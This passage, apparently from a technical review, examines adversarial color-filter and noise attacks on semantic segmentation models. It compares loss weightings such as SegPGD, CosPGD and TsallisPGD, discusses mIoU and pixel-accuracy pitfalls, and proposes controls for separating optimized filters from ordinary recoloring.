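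The number of iterations can decide the result. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet with PGD, a version of I-FGSM that starts from random noise. The model's mIoU on Cityscapes was 28.8% after 10 iterations, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. Using too few iterations can even change which model looks more robust. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) report that one attack made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations but less robust from five onward.

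Zhao and colleagues used 100 iterations on classifiers, but they do not report how damage to a segmentation map grows with the number of iterations. A tester should plot mIoU against iterations and run the attack until the curve flattens.

The worst image for the model may be neither the last one nor the one with the highest loss. Suppose the model first misclassifies half the pixels, with a true-class probability of 0.10, and classifies the other half correctly, with a probability of 0.90. The average loss is 1.20. Later, it misclassifies only 40% of the pixels, but their true-class probability has fallen to 0.01, while the rest are still correct at 0.90. The average loss has risen to 1.91, even though the model misclassifies fewer pixels.

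Gu and colleagues therefore track the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss. A filter has only 192 settings, so the easiest method is to save them at every iteration and keep the set that gives the lowest score. The tester has to decide in advance which score to use. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result separately for pixel accuracy and for mIoU, because the best attack on one may not be the best on the other.

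### Pixels that are already wrong

The example above points to a flaw in plain cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is $p_a - 1$, which has magnitude $1 - p_a$. For a pixel with $p_a = 0.90$, which the model still classifies correctly, the magnitude is 0.10. For a pixel with $p_a = 0.01$, it is 0.99, about ten times as large, although the model already misclassifies that pixel and lowering $p_a$ further gains nothing.

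In a filter attack, these pulls all act on the same few settings. If color affects all logits equally, 100 misclassified pixels with a correct-label probability of 0.01 exert a total pull of 99, while 900 correctly classified pixels with a probability of 0.90 exert 90. The misclassified tenth of the image can then move the filter's color curve away from the change that would make the model misclassify the other nine tenths.

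This problem doesn't arise for a classifier, because the attack is over once its only label is wrong. Applying the C&W loss to each pixel would also have limited the problem, because that loss drops a pixel from the gradient once it is misclassified by a margin of $\kappa$. AdvCF lost this cutoff when it switched to cross-entropy.

An objective that ignores misclassified pixels entirely does nothing to keep them misclassified, so the next change to the curve may restore their correct labels. This risk is probably greater for a filter than for noise, since every step recolors almost the whole image.

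### How noise attacks weight the pixels

Several noise attacks deal with this by giving each pixel's cross-entropy a weight $w_a$, which changes the gradient to

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_a w_a \nabla \ell_a$$

They differ mainly in how the weight depends on the current prediction.

SegPGD, the attack by Gu and colleagues, gives correct pixels a weight of $1-\lambda$ and wrong ones a weight of $\lambda$, which grows over the $T$ iterations:

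$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

The attack starts with only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting correct and incorrect pixels almost equally. Gu and colleagues found that leaving $\lambda$ at zero worked less well because misclassified pixels became correct again. On one adversarially trained PSPNet, 100 iterations of SegPGD lowered mIoU on Pascal VOC to 9.7%, compared with 13.9% for PGD. On a version trained against longer attacks, the gap was less than one percentage point.

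CosPGD replaces the split between right and wrong with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities $\mathbf{p}_a$ and the true label. The label is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the weight comes to

$$w_a = \frac{p_a}{\|\mathbf{p}_a\|_2}$$

The weight $w_a$ is near 1 for a confident correct pixel and near 0 for a confident mistake. Code for this loss should treat the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. If all the remaining probability is on one other class, the product $w_a\ell_a$ peaks at a true-class probability of about 0.4, so differentiating both factors would push the true-class probability of badly misclassified pixels back up toward that value.

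Agnihotri and colleagues tested noise of at most about 8 out of 255 on DeepLabV3. After 100 iterations, mIoU on Pascal VOC was 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, propose three other losses. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Against a single true class it simplifies to

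$$\ell_{\mathrm{JS}} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_a \log p_a - (1+p_a)\log(1+p_a)\big]$$

Its gradient shrinks to zero as $p_a$ approaches zero, so hopelessly wrong pixels fade out without an explicit rule.

The second, masked cross-entropy, counts only the pixels that are currently correct. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this can make pixels oscillate between right and wrong. The third, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by $N_y$, the number of pixels of its class in the training images. This version targets mIoU, which can't be optimized one image at a time because it pools all test images. However, it has an upper limit that can. The IoU of a class never exceeds the class's accuracy, the share of its true pixels that the model labels correctly, because pixels wrongly given that label only enlarge the denominator of the IoU:

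$$\mathrm{IoU}_i \leq \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i} = \mathrm{accuracy}_i$$

Average per-class accuracy is an upper bound on mIoU, so lowering it also lowers the highest possible mIoU. For a filter on Pascal VOC, averaging over classes would keep the large background class from dominating the shared settings.

In one test, Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary UPerNet, a newer segmentation design, with noise of at most 1 out of 255. SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 12.9% and mIoU to 4.2%. Masked cross-entropy reduced them to 5.9% and 1.6%. The balanced version did slightly less damage to accuracy but more to mIoU, reducing them to 6.9% and 0.8%.

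No loss was strongest in every case, so the ensemble attack SEA combines all three. It runs each for 300 iterations and keeps the worst result. For accuracy, it selects the perturbed version of each image with the lowest accuracy. For mIoU, it starts with the attack that gives the lowest score on the whole test set, then swaps in other attacks image by image as long as the score keeps falling, usually for five to ten rounds. SEA reduced the UPerNet above to 4.9% accuracy and 0.6% mIoU.

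SEA also starts its search with a noise limit twice the final one, then lowers it to one and a half times and finally to the limit itself, which helps when the search gets stuck. A filter attack could lower its parameter bound in the same way, for instance from $\epsilon = 32$ to 16, although this is only a suggestion.

Two attacks from 2026 disagree about which correct pixels to attack first. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, start with the confident ones. Their loss has a parameter $q$ that controls the weight:

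$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p_a^{1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad w_a = p_a^{1-q}$$

Matyasko and colleagues estimate that a pixel has the most influence on the attack when its true-class probability is $(1-q)/(2-q)$. TsallisPGD raises $q$ from −2 to 1 during the run, which moves this peak from 0.75 to zero and turns the loss into ordinary cross-entropy by the end. They chose this schedule on separate validation images, then compared six losses in 21 settings. TsallisPGD had the best average rank, with 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU, where 1 is best. Masked cross-entropy was second for accuracy at 2.43, and CosPGD was second for mIoU at 2.57.

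The differences in damage between losses were sometimes small. On an adversarially trained UPerNet with a noise limit of 12, plain cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 23.2%, masked cross-entropy to 10.1% and TsallisPGD to 9.7%. At a limit of 4, plain cross-entropy reduced it to 65.5% and TsallisPGD to 64.7%. In these results, replacing plain cross-entropy mattered more than the choice of replacement, and it mattered most when the noise was strong enough to make much of the predicted map wrong.

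EroSeg starts from the other end. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. They begin with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, which are often near object outlines, and then raise the threshold:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = \beta = 0.8$$

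EroSeg is meant to spread errors from uncertain pixels to their more stable neighbors. Its threshold rises to 0.91 after one iteration and 0.996 after five, so the loss soon resembles masked cross-entropy. It also weights foreground pixels at 0.7 and background at 0.3. EroSeg brought mIoU on Pascal VOC below 3% by the tenth iteration. Song and colleagues compared it with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and one other attack. They did not compare it with TsallisPGD or the losses of Croce and colleagues, so it remains unclear which is the better starting point.

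The table applies each formula to the earlier example. The last column gives the pull of the wrong pixel at 0.01 divided by that of the correct pixel at 0.90, assuming both belong to the same class and all the remaining probability is on one other class.

| Loss | Weight on a pixel's cross-entropy | Wrong pixel's relative pull |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 9.9 |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 |
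| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 3.3 |
| SegPGD, last iteration | About 0.5 for both | Nearly 9.9 |
| CosPGD | $p_a/\lVert\mathbf{p}_a\rVert_2$ | 0.10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac{1}{2}p_a\log\big((1+p_a)/p_a\big)$ | 0.68 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| TsallisPGD, $q=-2$ | $p_a^3$ | 0.00001 |
| TsallisPGD, $q=0$ | $p_a$ | 0.11 |
| EroSeg, after one iteration | Class weight if correct and below the threshold, otherwise 0 | 0 |

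Rankings of these attacks vary between studies. Croce and colleagues found CosPGD weaker than SegPGD in all 18 settings, measured by pixel accuracy, while Matyasko and colleagues ranked CosPGD clearly higher on average. The optimizer may partly explain the difference, since Matyasko and colleagues used the same one for every loss.

No published filter attack appears to use any of these losses. The five papers tested them with noise, and both AdvCF and the method of Zhong and colleagues use plain cross-entropy. AdvCF's published scores may therefore understate what the filter can do within its bound. The gain from changing the loss could be large, because wrong and correct pixels share the same settings, or small, because 192 numbers may not allow a much better solution under any loss.

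These weightings are easy to try because they only multiply each pixel's loss and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A sensible test would run plain cross-entropy for comparison with published scores, then balanced masked cross-entropy and the TsallisPGD schedule, and keep the most damaging result.

### Aiming at one class or region

An average over all pixels gives little weight to small objects. A pedestrian of 500 pixels makes up about 0.1% of a street scene with 524,288 pixels, so it will have little effect on the curves. Halmosi and colleagues found that noise often fools models more easily on small objects than on large ones, but noise, unlike the curves, can change those 500 pixels separately from the rest of the image.

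To aim at a region $R$, a tester can average the loss over that region and subtract a penalty for changes elsewhere:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{a \in R} \ell_a \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{N-|R|}\sum_{a \notin R} \hat{\ell}_a$$

Here $\hat{\ell}_a$ is the cross-entropy against the model's original prediction, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to the rest of the map. When the attack targets a class, $R$ includes all pixels of that class.

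*SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a physical patch attack. In one scenario, using a mask to focus the loss on the target object raised the attack's success rate on SegFormer from 10.7% to 83.1%, but on DeepLabV3 only from 87.8% to 90.3%.

The mask changes the search objective, but the filter's curves still recolor the whole photo, so the two parts of $L_R$ may favor opposite changes to the same settings. Differences in color can partly reduce this conflict. By raising one setting and lowering its neighbor by the same amount, the attack can change the curve in one narrow band of intensities and leave the rest as it was. If a pedestrian wears a bright red coat on a gray street, few other pixels may fall in such a band, whereas a gray coat shares its bands with the street. The attack could still work on the gray coat, because the model also uses shape and surroundings and may react differently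 to the same color change in two places.

An attacker may also want a particular wrong map, in which case the search lowers the cross-entropy against the target labels and the step goes against the gradient again. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) includes noise attacks meant to make the model return the map of a different street scene. A global filter is badly suited to this because it would have to make cars and people appear at chosen positions with a rule that ignores position.

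A single target class is more plausible. Croce and colleagues show noise attacks that push the whole map toward "grass" or "sky," and a green or blue tint might do something similar. However, Zhao and colleagues consider targeted color attacks hard even on classifiers, and tested only untargeted ones. Using separate curves for each region, as *ColorFool* does with its recoloring, would give the attack more control, but the filter would no longer be one rule for the whole image.

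## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

The published evidence on how much a filter harms semantic segmentation consists of one table of sixteen numbers. Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC. They attacked four models, pairing each of two segmentation designs, DeepLab-v3 and PSPNet, with 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the ResNet classifier. They then scored each set of filtered images on all four models.

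The scores are mIoU ratios, so 100% would mean no loss of accuracy. Each row lists the model whose gradients were used to create the filter, and each column lists the model that segmented the filtered images.

| Filter optimized on | DeepLab-50 | DeepLab-101 | PSPNet-50 | PSPNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-50 | **44.8** | 73.8 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| DeepLab-101 | 76.6 | **44.6** | 64.4 | 65.3 |
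| PSPNet-50 | 74.9 | 74.8 | **27.6** | 47.8 |
| PSPNet-101 | 73.1 | 70.9 | 44.2 | **31.0** |

The white-box ratios, in bold, range from 27.6% to 44.8% and average 37%. The ratios between models range from 44.2% to 76.6% and average 66%. The two ranges overlap slightly only because filters made on one PSPNet damaged the other nearly as much as the one they were made on. The ratio for every other pair of models was at least 60.9%. The number of layers made little difference. The two DeepLabs had almost the same white-box ratio, and the larger PSPNet kept only 3.4 percentage points more than the smaller one.

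A ratio doesn't say how good the remaining map is. Zhao and colleagues give the original mIoU only for the two 50-layer models, 68.64% for DeepLab and 73.94% for PSPNet. Multiplying these by the more precise ratios in the first version of the study gives the mIoU after each attack:

| Filter optimized on | mIoU of DeepLab-50 | mIoU of PSPNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| DeepLab-50 | 30.7% | 45.1% |
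| DeepLab-101 | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| PSPNet-50 | 51.4% | 20.4% |
| PSPNet-101 | 50.2% | 32.7% |

When each model is attacked with the filter made for it, PSPNet loses 53.5 points and DeepLab loses 37.9. PSPNet goes from 5 points ahead of DeepLab to 10 points behind. Its score under attack, 20.4%, is still well above that of an all-background map, which is under 4%.

These results come from one dataset and one attack strength. The study lists no separate settings for segmentation, so its defaults of 64 pieces and $\epsilon = 16$ presumably apply. The table has no results at other bounds, so it doesn't show whether a mild filter would cause a little of this accuracy loss or most of it.

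### Does dilated convolution protect DeepLab?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DeepLab's advantage comes from its dilated convolution, which can learn features at several scales. This may make it harder for the attack to find one change that works everywhere.

A convolution computes each output from a small neighborhood of inputs, and dilation spreads that neighborhood out. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, which introduced DeepLab-v3, write it as

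$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r \cdot k]\, w[k]$$

where $w$ holds the filter's weights and $r$ is the dilation rate. With $r = 1$ this is an ordinary convolution. With $r = 6$, a 3 by 3 filter still has nine weights, but it spans 13 cells in each direction. DeepLab-v3 runs three such filters side by side, at rates of 6, 12 and 18 in its basic configuration, and combines the results.

The problem with the explanation is that PSPNet also uses dilated convolution, so dilated convolution in itself can't be what separates the two designs. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), a different group from the one behind AdvCF, state in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* that they extract features with a dilated ResNet.

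The use of multiple scales doesn't distinguish DeepLab-v3 from PSPNet any better than dilation does, because both models combine several scales in their final stage. DeepLab-v3 uses several dilation rates, while PSPNet averages the features over grids of 1, 4, 9 and 36 regions and attaches those averages to the features at each position.

The averaging itself might matter more. In PSPNet, regional averages supply about half of the channels that go into the final layers, while in DeepLab-v3 one image-wide average supplies a fifth. A color curve recolors the whole photo by one rule, so it could shift those averages and disturb the predictions at all positions at once. This is only a hypothesis, and some evidence points against a cause specific to color. PSPNet also did worse than versions of DeepLab in the noise attacks of Arnab and colleagues, and in those of Agnihotri and colleagues when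 the attack ran for at least five iterations.

Another possible cause is that the two models differ in how well they were trained, as well as in design. Chen and colleagues reported 85.7% mIoU for DeepLab-v3 on the Pascal VOC test set, and Zhao, Shi and colleagues reported 85.4% for PSPNet. Those were each design's best results, and they were measured on different images from those in the AdvCF study, so lower scores in that study are expected. But the two designs' best results were within 0.3 points of each other, while the DeepLab model attacked in the AdvCF study was 5 points behind the PSPNet model.

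The table shows that these two PSPNets were more vulnerable than these two DeepLabs, but the reason is unknown. Testing whether the final stage is responsible would take a controlled comparison that changes only that stage and keeps the same ResNet, training images and schedule.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

The choice of metric can make the same attack look harmless or severe. Take a photo of 10,000 pixels in which a person covers 400 and the rest is background. If a filter makes the model label the entire person as background, 9,600 pixels are still correct, so pixel accuracy is 96%. The IoU is 96% for background and zero for person, which gives

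$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9600}{10000} + \frac{0}{400}\right) = 48\%$$

When an attack makes the model miss the person who is the only object in a photo, pixel accuracy barely drops, but mIoU falls by half because it weights the person and the background equally.

Pixel accuracy and mIoU can be far apart even without an attack. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes, a 50-layer PSPNet had a pixel accuracy of 80.0% and an mIoU of 41.7%. A simpler network without the regional averages had 78.0% and 37.2%, so PSPNet was 2 points better in pixel accuracy and 4.5 points better in mIoU.

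Zhao and colleagues report only mIoU ratios, and very different kinds of damage can produce the same ratio. Suppose the attacked PSPNet still labels all background pixels correctly, recognizes 17.5% of the pixels of each object class, and labels the rest as background. If background covers 75% of all pixels, its mIoU is 20.4%, the score in the table, but its pixel accuracy is still 79%. A model that segments three or four classes perfectly and misses all the others could have about the same mIoU. A tester should therefore publish the IoU of each class before and after the attack, which requires no extra computation because these numbers are already used to calculate mIoU.

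The score also depends on how the program combines results across images. The usual method adds up the pixel counts over the whole test set and computes each class's IoU once. Computing mIoU for each image and averaging the results can give erratic scores. Suppose the model segments the photo above correctly except for one background pixel, which it labels as horse. Horse then counts as a third class with an IoU of zero, and the image's mIoU drops from 100% to 67%.

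Pooling the counts avoids this, but small objects then barely affect the score. Suppose 99 photos each contain a person of 4,000 pixels, and one contains a distant person of 400 pixels. If the filter erases only the distant person, the pooled IoU for person falls from 100% to 99.9%. It helps to report, alongside the pooled mIoU, how many objects lost more than half of their pixels. This requires labels for individual objects, which Pascal VOC and Cityscapes provide for many of their classes.

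### Separating the optimized filter from ordinary color change

A segmentation model might lose accuracy under any strong recoloring, so a low mIoU after an attack could just mean that the model handles unusual colors badly and that the optimization added little. To measure how much the optimization added, a tester has to compare the attack with an ordinary edit of similar strength on the same model.

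Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for classifiers, using two popular Instagram styles called Nashville and Toaster. They applied each style to the test photos as it is. They also ran a version of AdvCF that steers its search toward the style:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\mathrm{CW}}(F_\theta(x)) + \lambda\,\|F_\theta(x) - x_{\mathrm{enh}}\|_2^2$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{enh}}$ is the photo with the Instagram style, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The first term is AdvCF's usual loss, and the second pulls the colors toward the chosen style.

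| Photos | Accuracy with plain style | Accuracy with AdvCF in that style |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | 86.2% | 8.7% |
| Toaster | 87.8% | 8.5% |

Accuracy on the original photos was 95.1%. The plain styles lowered it by 7 to 9 percentage points and the optimized versions by about 86, so ordinary color change accounts for roughly a tenth of the total loss. The first version of the study gives the drops for the plain styles as 13.4% and 12.2%, apparently counting from 100% instead of 95.1%, but even with those figures the optimization would account for most of the loss.

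The study includes the same control for a model that rates the aesthetic quality of photos. The plain styles made the model misjudge 1.6% to 1.7% of high-quality photos as low-quality, compared with 25.6% and 39.3% for the optimized versions.

The match isn't perfect in either task. The attack is only weakly constrained to follow the style, so it can change the image more than the Instagram filter does. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the plain styles changed the pixels, and some of the gap could come from the size of the edit.

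For segmentation, the paper reports scores only for optimized filters, with no baseline from unoptimized ones. Its appendix adds example images but no further scores. Any strong recoloring might therefore have caused an unknown share of the white-box losses of 55% to 72% of mIoU.

Testing filters on models they were not made for gives a rough idea of how much of the loss depends on fitting the filter to the model. A filter made to fool PSPNet makes the same kind of edit under the same bound as one made to fool DeepLab, but it is not fitted to DeepLab. Filters made on the two PSPNets removed 25% to 27% of DeepLab-50's mIoU, compared with 55% for the filter made on DeepLab-50 itself. Filters made on the two DeepLabs removed 36% to 39% of PSPNet-50's mIoU, compared with 72% for the filter made on PSPNet-50 itself. If strong recoloring alone caused most of the loss, the filters made on other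 models should have removed nearly as much. So about half of the loss seems to depend on fitting the filter to the particular model, provided that the filters changed the photos by similar amounts. The other half is a mix of ordinary sensitivity to color and weaknesses that the models share, which can't be separated using the table.

A better control is easy to build. Random curves are a poor choice because, with 64 pieces, they hardly change the photo. Instead, a tester can save the 192 settings that the attack found for each photo and apply them to a different photo. The swapped curves are as strong as the optimized ones and have the same general look, but they no longer fit the image. The total loss then splits into two parts:

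$$\underbrace{m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{own}}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(m_{\mathrm{clean}} - m_{\mathrm{swapped}})}_{\text{strong recoloring}} + \underbrace{(m_{\mathrm{swapped}} - m_{\mathrm{own}})}_{\text{fit to the photo}}$$

where each $m$ is an mIoU. If swapped curves lowered mIoU from 70% to 55% and each photo's own curves lowered it to 25%, then 15 of the 45 points would come from strong recoloring and 30 from fitting the curve to the photo. The first part would still include any weakness that the attack exploits in the same way on every image. Running ordinary presets such as the Instagram styles would show how much of it a normal user could cause by accident. Both controls are cheap, since the model only has to segment the edited photos and no search is necessary.

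### Worst-case color shifts in anomaly segmentation

One later study, *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024), does compare a single color change for all images with a separate one for each. It tests WinCLIP, a method that finds defects in photos of products, such as a crack in a hazelnut shell. WinCLIP builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and needs no training on the item it inspects. Its task is related to semantic segmentation, but it gives every pixel an anomaly score instead of a class label, so its scores can't be compared with an mIoU ratio.

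Stangl and colleagues rotated each photo by up to 90 degrees in either direction, shifted all its hues by any single amount, and shifted all its saturations by a single amount of at most 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. After WinCLIP had processed the photo, they rotated its output back to line up with the true defect map. Hosseini and Poovendran had used the same two color shifts on classifiers, but Stangl and colleagues could use gradients to search for the amounts.

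The search maximized the loss

$$l = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{y}_i (1 - y_i)}{\sum_i (1 - y_i)} - \frac{\sum_i \tilde{y}_i\, y_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the anomaly score of pixel $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a defective pixel and 0 for a sound one. (The original adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The loss is the average score of the sound pixels minus the average score of the defective ones. Because it averages the two groups separately, a small scratch has as much influence on the search as the rest of the photo.

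Each search took up to 200 steps from five starting points: the unedited photo and four random settings. Stangl and colleagues found that the random starts were crucial. For a photo with a defect, they kept the settings that gave the worst score on that photo rather than those with the highest loss.

The main metric is pixel-level AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 50%. A second metric, AUPRO, measures how well the map covers each defective region, giving large and small defects equal weight.

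#### One shift for all images

In the first test, Stangl and colleagues applied the same shift to every photo in a test set and varied only one of the three numbers at a time. On six kinds of item from the MVTec dataset, the best and worst hue shifts differed by up to 15 points of AUROC. Pills and metal nuts were among the most sensitive. Photos of screws are gray, so hue had no effect on them. Rotation made a difference of up to 10 points.

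The ranges were much wider on VisA, a harder dataset. For one item, a type of macaroni, changing the hue moved AUROC by up to 40 points. These ranges are differences between the best and worst shifts, so they are at least as large as the loss relative to the unedited photos. Still, a single hue shift, not fitted to any particular photo, caused a large change.

#### A separate shift for each image

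The second test searched for the worst settings for each photo. The paper gives exact numbers for the joint search, which combines hue, saturation and rotation. They cover three versions of CLIP, including FARE, which its developers fine-tuned to resist noise attacks.

| CLIP version | Dataset | AUROC, original | AUROC, worst case | AUPRO, original | AUPRO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16+ | MVTec | 80.1% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 23.6% |
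| ViT-B/16+ | VisA | 76.4% | 40.3% | 55.4% | 16.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | MVTec | 59.1% | 26.4% | 21.9% | 4.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | VisA | 59.3% | 19.9% | 26.3% | 3.6% |
| ViT-L/14, FARE | MVTec | 37.7% | 24.2% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| ViT-L/14, FARE | VisA | 30.6% | 16.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The best version, ViT-B/16+, lost 20 points of AUROC on MVTec and 36 on VisA. It ended below 50% on VisA, which means that normal pixels tended to score higher than defective ones. FARE lost the least, but it was already below 50% before the attack, so it had little useful performance to lose. Ranking the three versions by the size of the drop would therefore favor FARE, even though it works worst.

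Some of the loss may come from how AUROC combines photos. For defect-free photos, the search raised the anomaly scores as far as it could. The final AUROC compares pixels from all photos of an item, so raising the scores of defect-free photos lowers the AUROC even if the model still locates the defect within each defective photo.

Stangl and colleagues report the effect of color alone in bar charts and text, so the table has no figures for it. Of the three single changes, hue did the most damage on average on VisA, while the results on MVTec varied with the version of CLIP. Combinations of only hue and saturation generally did more damage than those that included rotation.

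That last result is odd, because the joint search could have left the angle at zero and used the same colors. A perfect search should do at least as much damage with rotation as without it. Stangl and colleagues attribute the result to the angle, which affects the loss so unevenly that the search gets stuck. The figures in the table are therefore probably not the true worst case, and color alone can do at least as much damage as the joint figures show.

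AdvCF has only been tested with a separate curve for each photo. Searching for one curve that lowers a segmentation model's accuracy across a whole test set would show how much of the loss comes from a general weakness to certain colors. A single curve would also be closer to the effect of a badly adjusted camera, which applies the same change to every frame.

### Changes that nobody optimized

Benchmarks of ordinary image changes give some idea of how newer segmentation models perform without an attacker. The largest, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), evaluates 76 trained segmentation models across four datasets. It applies 15 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog, brightness and contrast, and uses the lowest resulting mIoU as the model's score. Like Stangl and colleagues' first test, it picks the single change that is worst for the whole dataset.

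Transformer models lost clearly less accuracy than convolutional ones. InternImage did best but still lost a lot of accuracy. DeepLab-v3 generalized poorly, so its better results against AdvCF don't reflect a general resistance to changed images.

The benchmark can't replace a color-filter test. Its 15 corruptions don't include hue shifts, saturation shifts or color curves, and its score is based only on the corruption the model handles worst, so a low score may reflect blur or noise instead of brightness or contrast. A high score is more informative because it means the model did reasonably well on all 15, including brightness and contrast.

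*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also includes noise attacks. Almost every model failed completely at the usual limit of 8/255, so the test could not show which models were more robust. A filter test with too loose a bound could have the same problem, which is another reason to report several bounds. When the noise was limited by its total size instead of the largest change to a pixel, models that resisted the attack also tended to handle corruptions better. The link was not strong, so good results on ordinary changes are weak evidence of robustness to optimized ones.

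Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, testing both kinds of change on the same 11,186 photos. Segment Anything, Meta's 2023 model, outlines the object at a point chosen by the user but does not name its class. Its mIoU on the original photos was 95.4%. At the highest severity, most of the 15 corruptions lowered it by less than 12%. Zoom blur lowered it most, and fog lowered it very little. The strongest noise attack, at a limit of 8 out of 255, lowered it by 35 points to about 60%.

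Both results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. Segment Anything returns several candidate outlines for each point, and Huang, Cao and colleagues always scored the best one. A user without the true outline couldn't reliably pick it. The gap between ordinary and optimized changes is still large, but the optimized change was noise, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gap would be for an optimized filter.

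In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) tested Segment Anything on Cityscapes street photos that image-generating networks had altered to show night, snow, wet roads or drops on the windshield. They had the model outline everything in each original photo, kept the largest regions, and took the center of each. They then had it outline the region at each of those points in the altered photo and measured the IoU between the two outlines.

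| Condition | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original weather | – | 0.76 |
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Wet | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The values come from the paper's table; its text swaps the wet and night values. They measure the model's consistency, not its accuracy, because the reference is the model's own output on the original photo, so an improved outline would count as a loss. The test also has no result for the unaltered photo, where outlining everything and outlining from a single point might already disagree. Because the test keeps only the largest regions, it gives little information about distant pedestrians.

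Jankowski and colleagues point out that snow, night and wet roads mostly change color, while drops change texture, and that Segment Anything relies heavily on texture. Drops did more damage than snow or wet roads, but less than night. Combined conditions reduced the overlap more than their separate effects would suggest. If night and drops acted independently, the result would be about 0.70 × 0.76, or 0.53, but it was measured at 0.39. Snow with drops came to 0.54 instead of 0.66. A color change that does limited harm in clear weather may therefore do more when the camera's view is already poor, and testing filters only on clean photos would miss this.

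## Reading what changes in the segmentation map

The mIoU ratios measure how much of a segmentation map a filter damages but not what the damage looks like. Zhao and colleagues also examined corrupted maps and described three patterns: a foreground object disappears into the background, an object appears where there is none, or an object keeps its outline but takes the wrong class.

The paper illustrates these patterns with selected photos and predictions from the 50-layer PSPNet, the model that AdvCF damaged most, and does not count how often each pattern occurs. The figure in the 2020 version compares the attacked predictions with the true labels, not with the model's predictions on the unfiltered photos. The PSPNet made mistakes before any attack, so some of the errors in the figure may not be caused by the filter.

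The three categories also don't distinguish a filter attack from any other attack on Pascal VOC. The dataset has one background class and 20 object classes, so a wrong pixel can only be an object pixel labeled as background, a background pixel labeled as an object, or an object pixel given another object's class. The substantive claim is that a filter's errors cover whole, recognizable objects, whereas noise causes what Zhao and colleagues call "irregular corruptions." They take this description of noise from earlier papers and do not show a noise attack on the same photos.

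### Noise can also leave a plausible map

An attack that only tries to make as many pixels wrong as possible naturally produces irregular patches. If the attacker instead chooses a target map, noise can produce much tidier errors. Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if a person monitoring the system would not become suspicious. The change to the photo has to be subtle, and the map has to look mostly as that person would expect. They designed their pedestrian-removing noise to meet both conditions.

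Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, tried three such manipulations on street scenes: removing, adding and moving people. (This is not the Chen behind DeepLab-v3.) They trained a network to generate noise for each photo that changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. To remove a person, they gave each person pixel the class the model had ranked second, which was often something plausible nearby, such as a wall or sidewalk.

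In the table, the first number is the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label, and the second is the share of all other pixels that kept their original label. The attacked model was a fully convolutional network, the early design by Shelhamer and colleagues.

| Manipulation | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people vanish | 74.7% / 91.4% | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.4% / 96.4% |
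| Add people | 91.3% / 92.8% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 78.7% / 88.6% |
| Move people | 67.7% / 88.7% | 66.5% / 90.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Some example maps still had remnants of the people the attack was meant to remove, and even a high preservation rate allows many stray errors. If people cover 1% of a 1024 by 512 photo, then at the Cityscapes rates the attack hides about 3,900 person pixels and changes about 44,600 other pixels. Those other changes might be barely visible if they follow existing outlines, but the rates don't measure where they occur.

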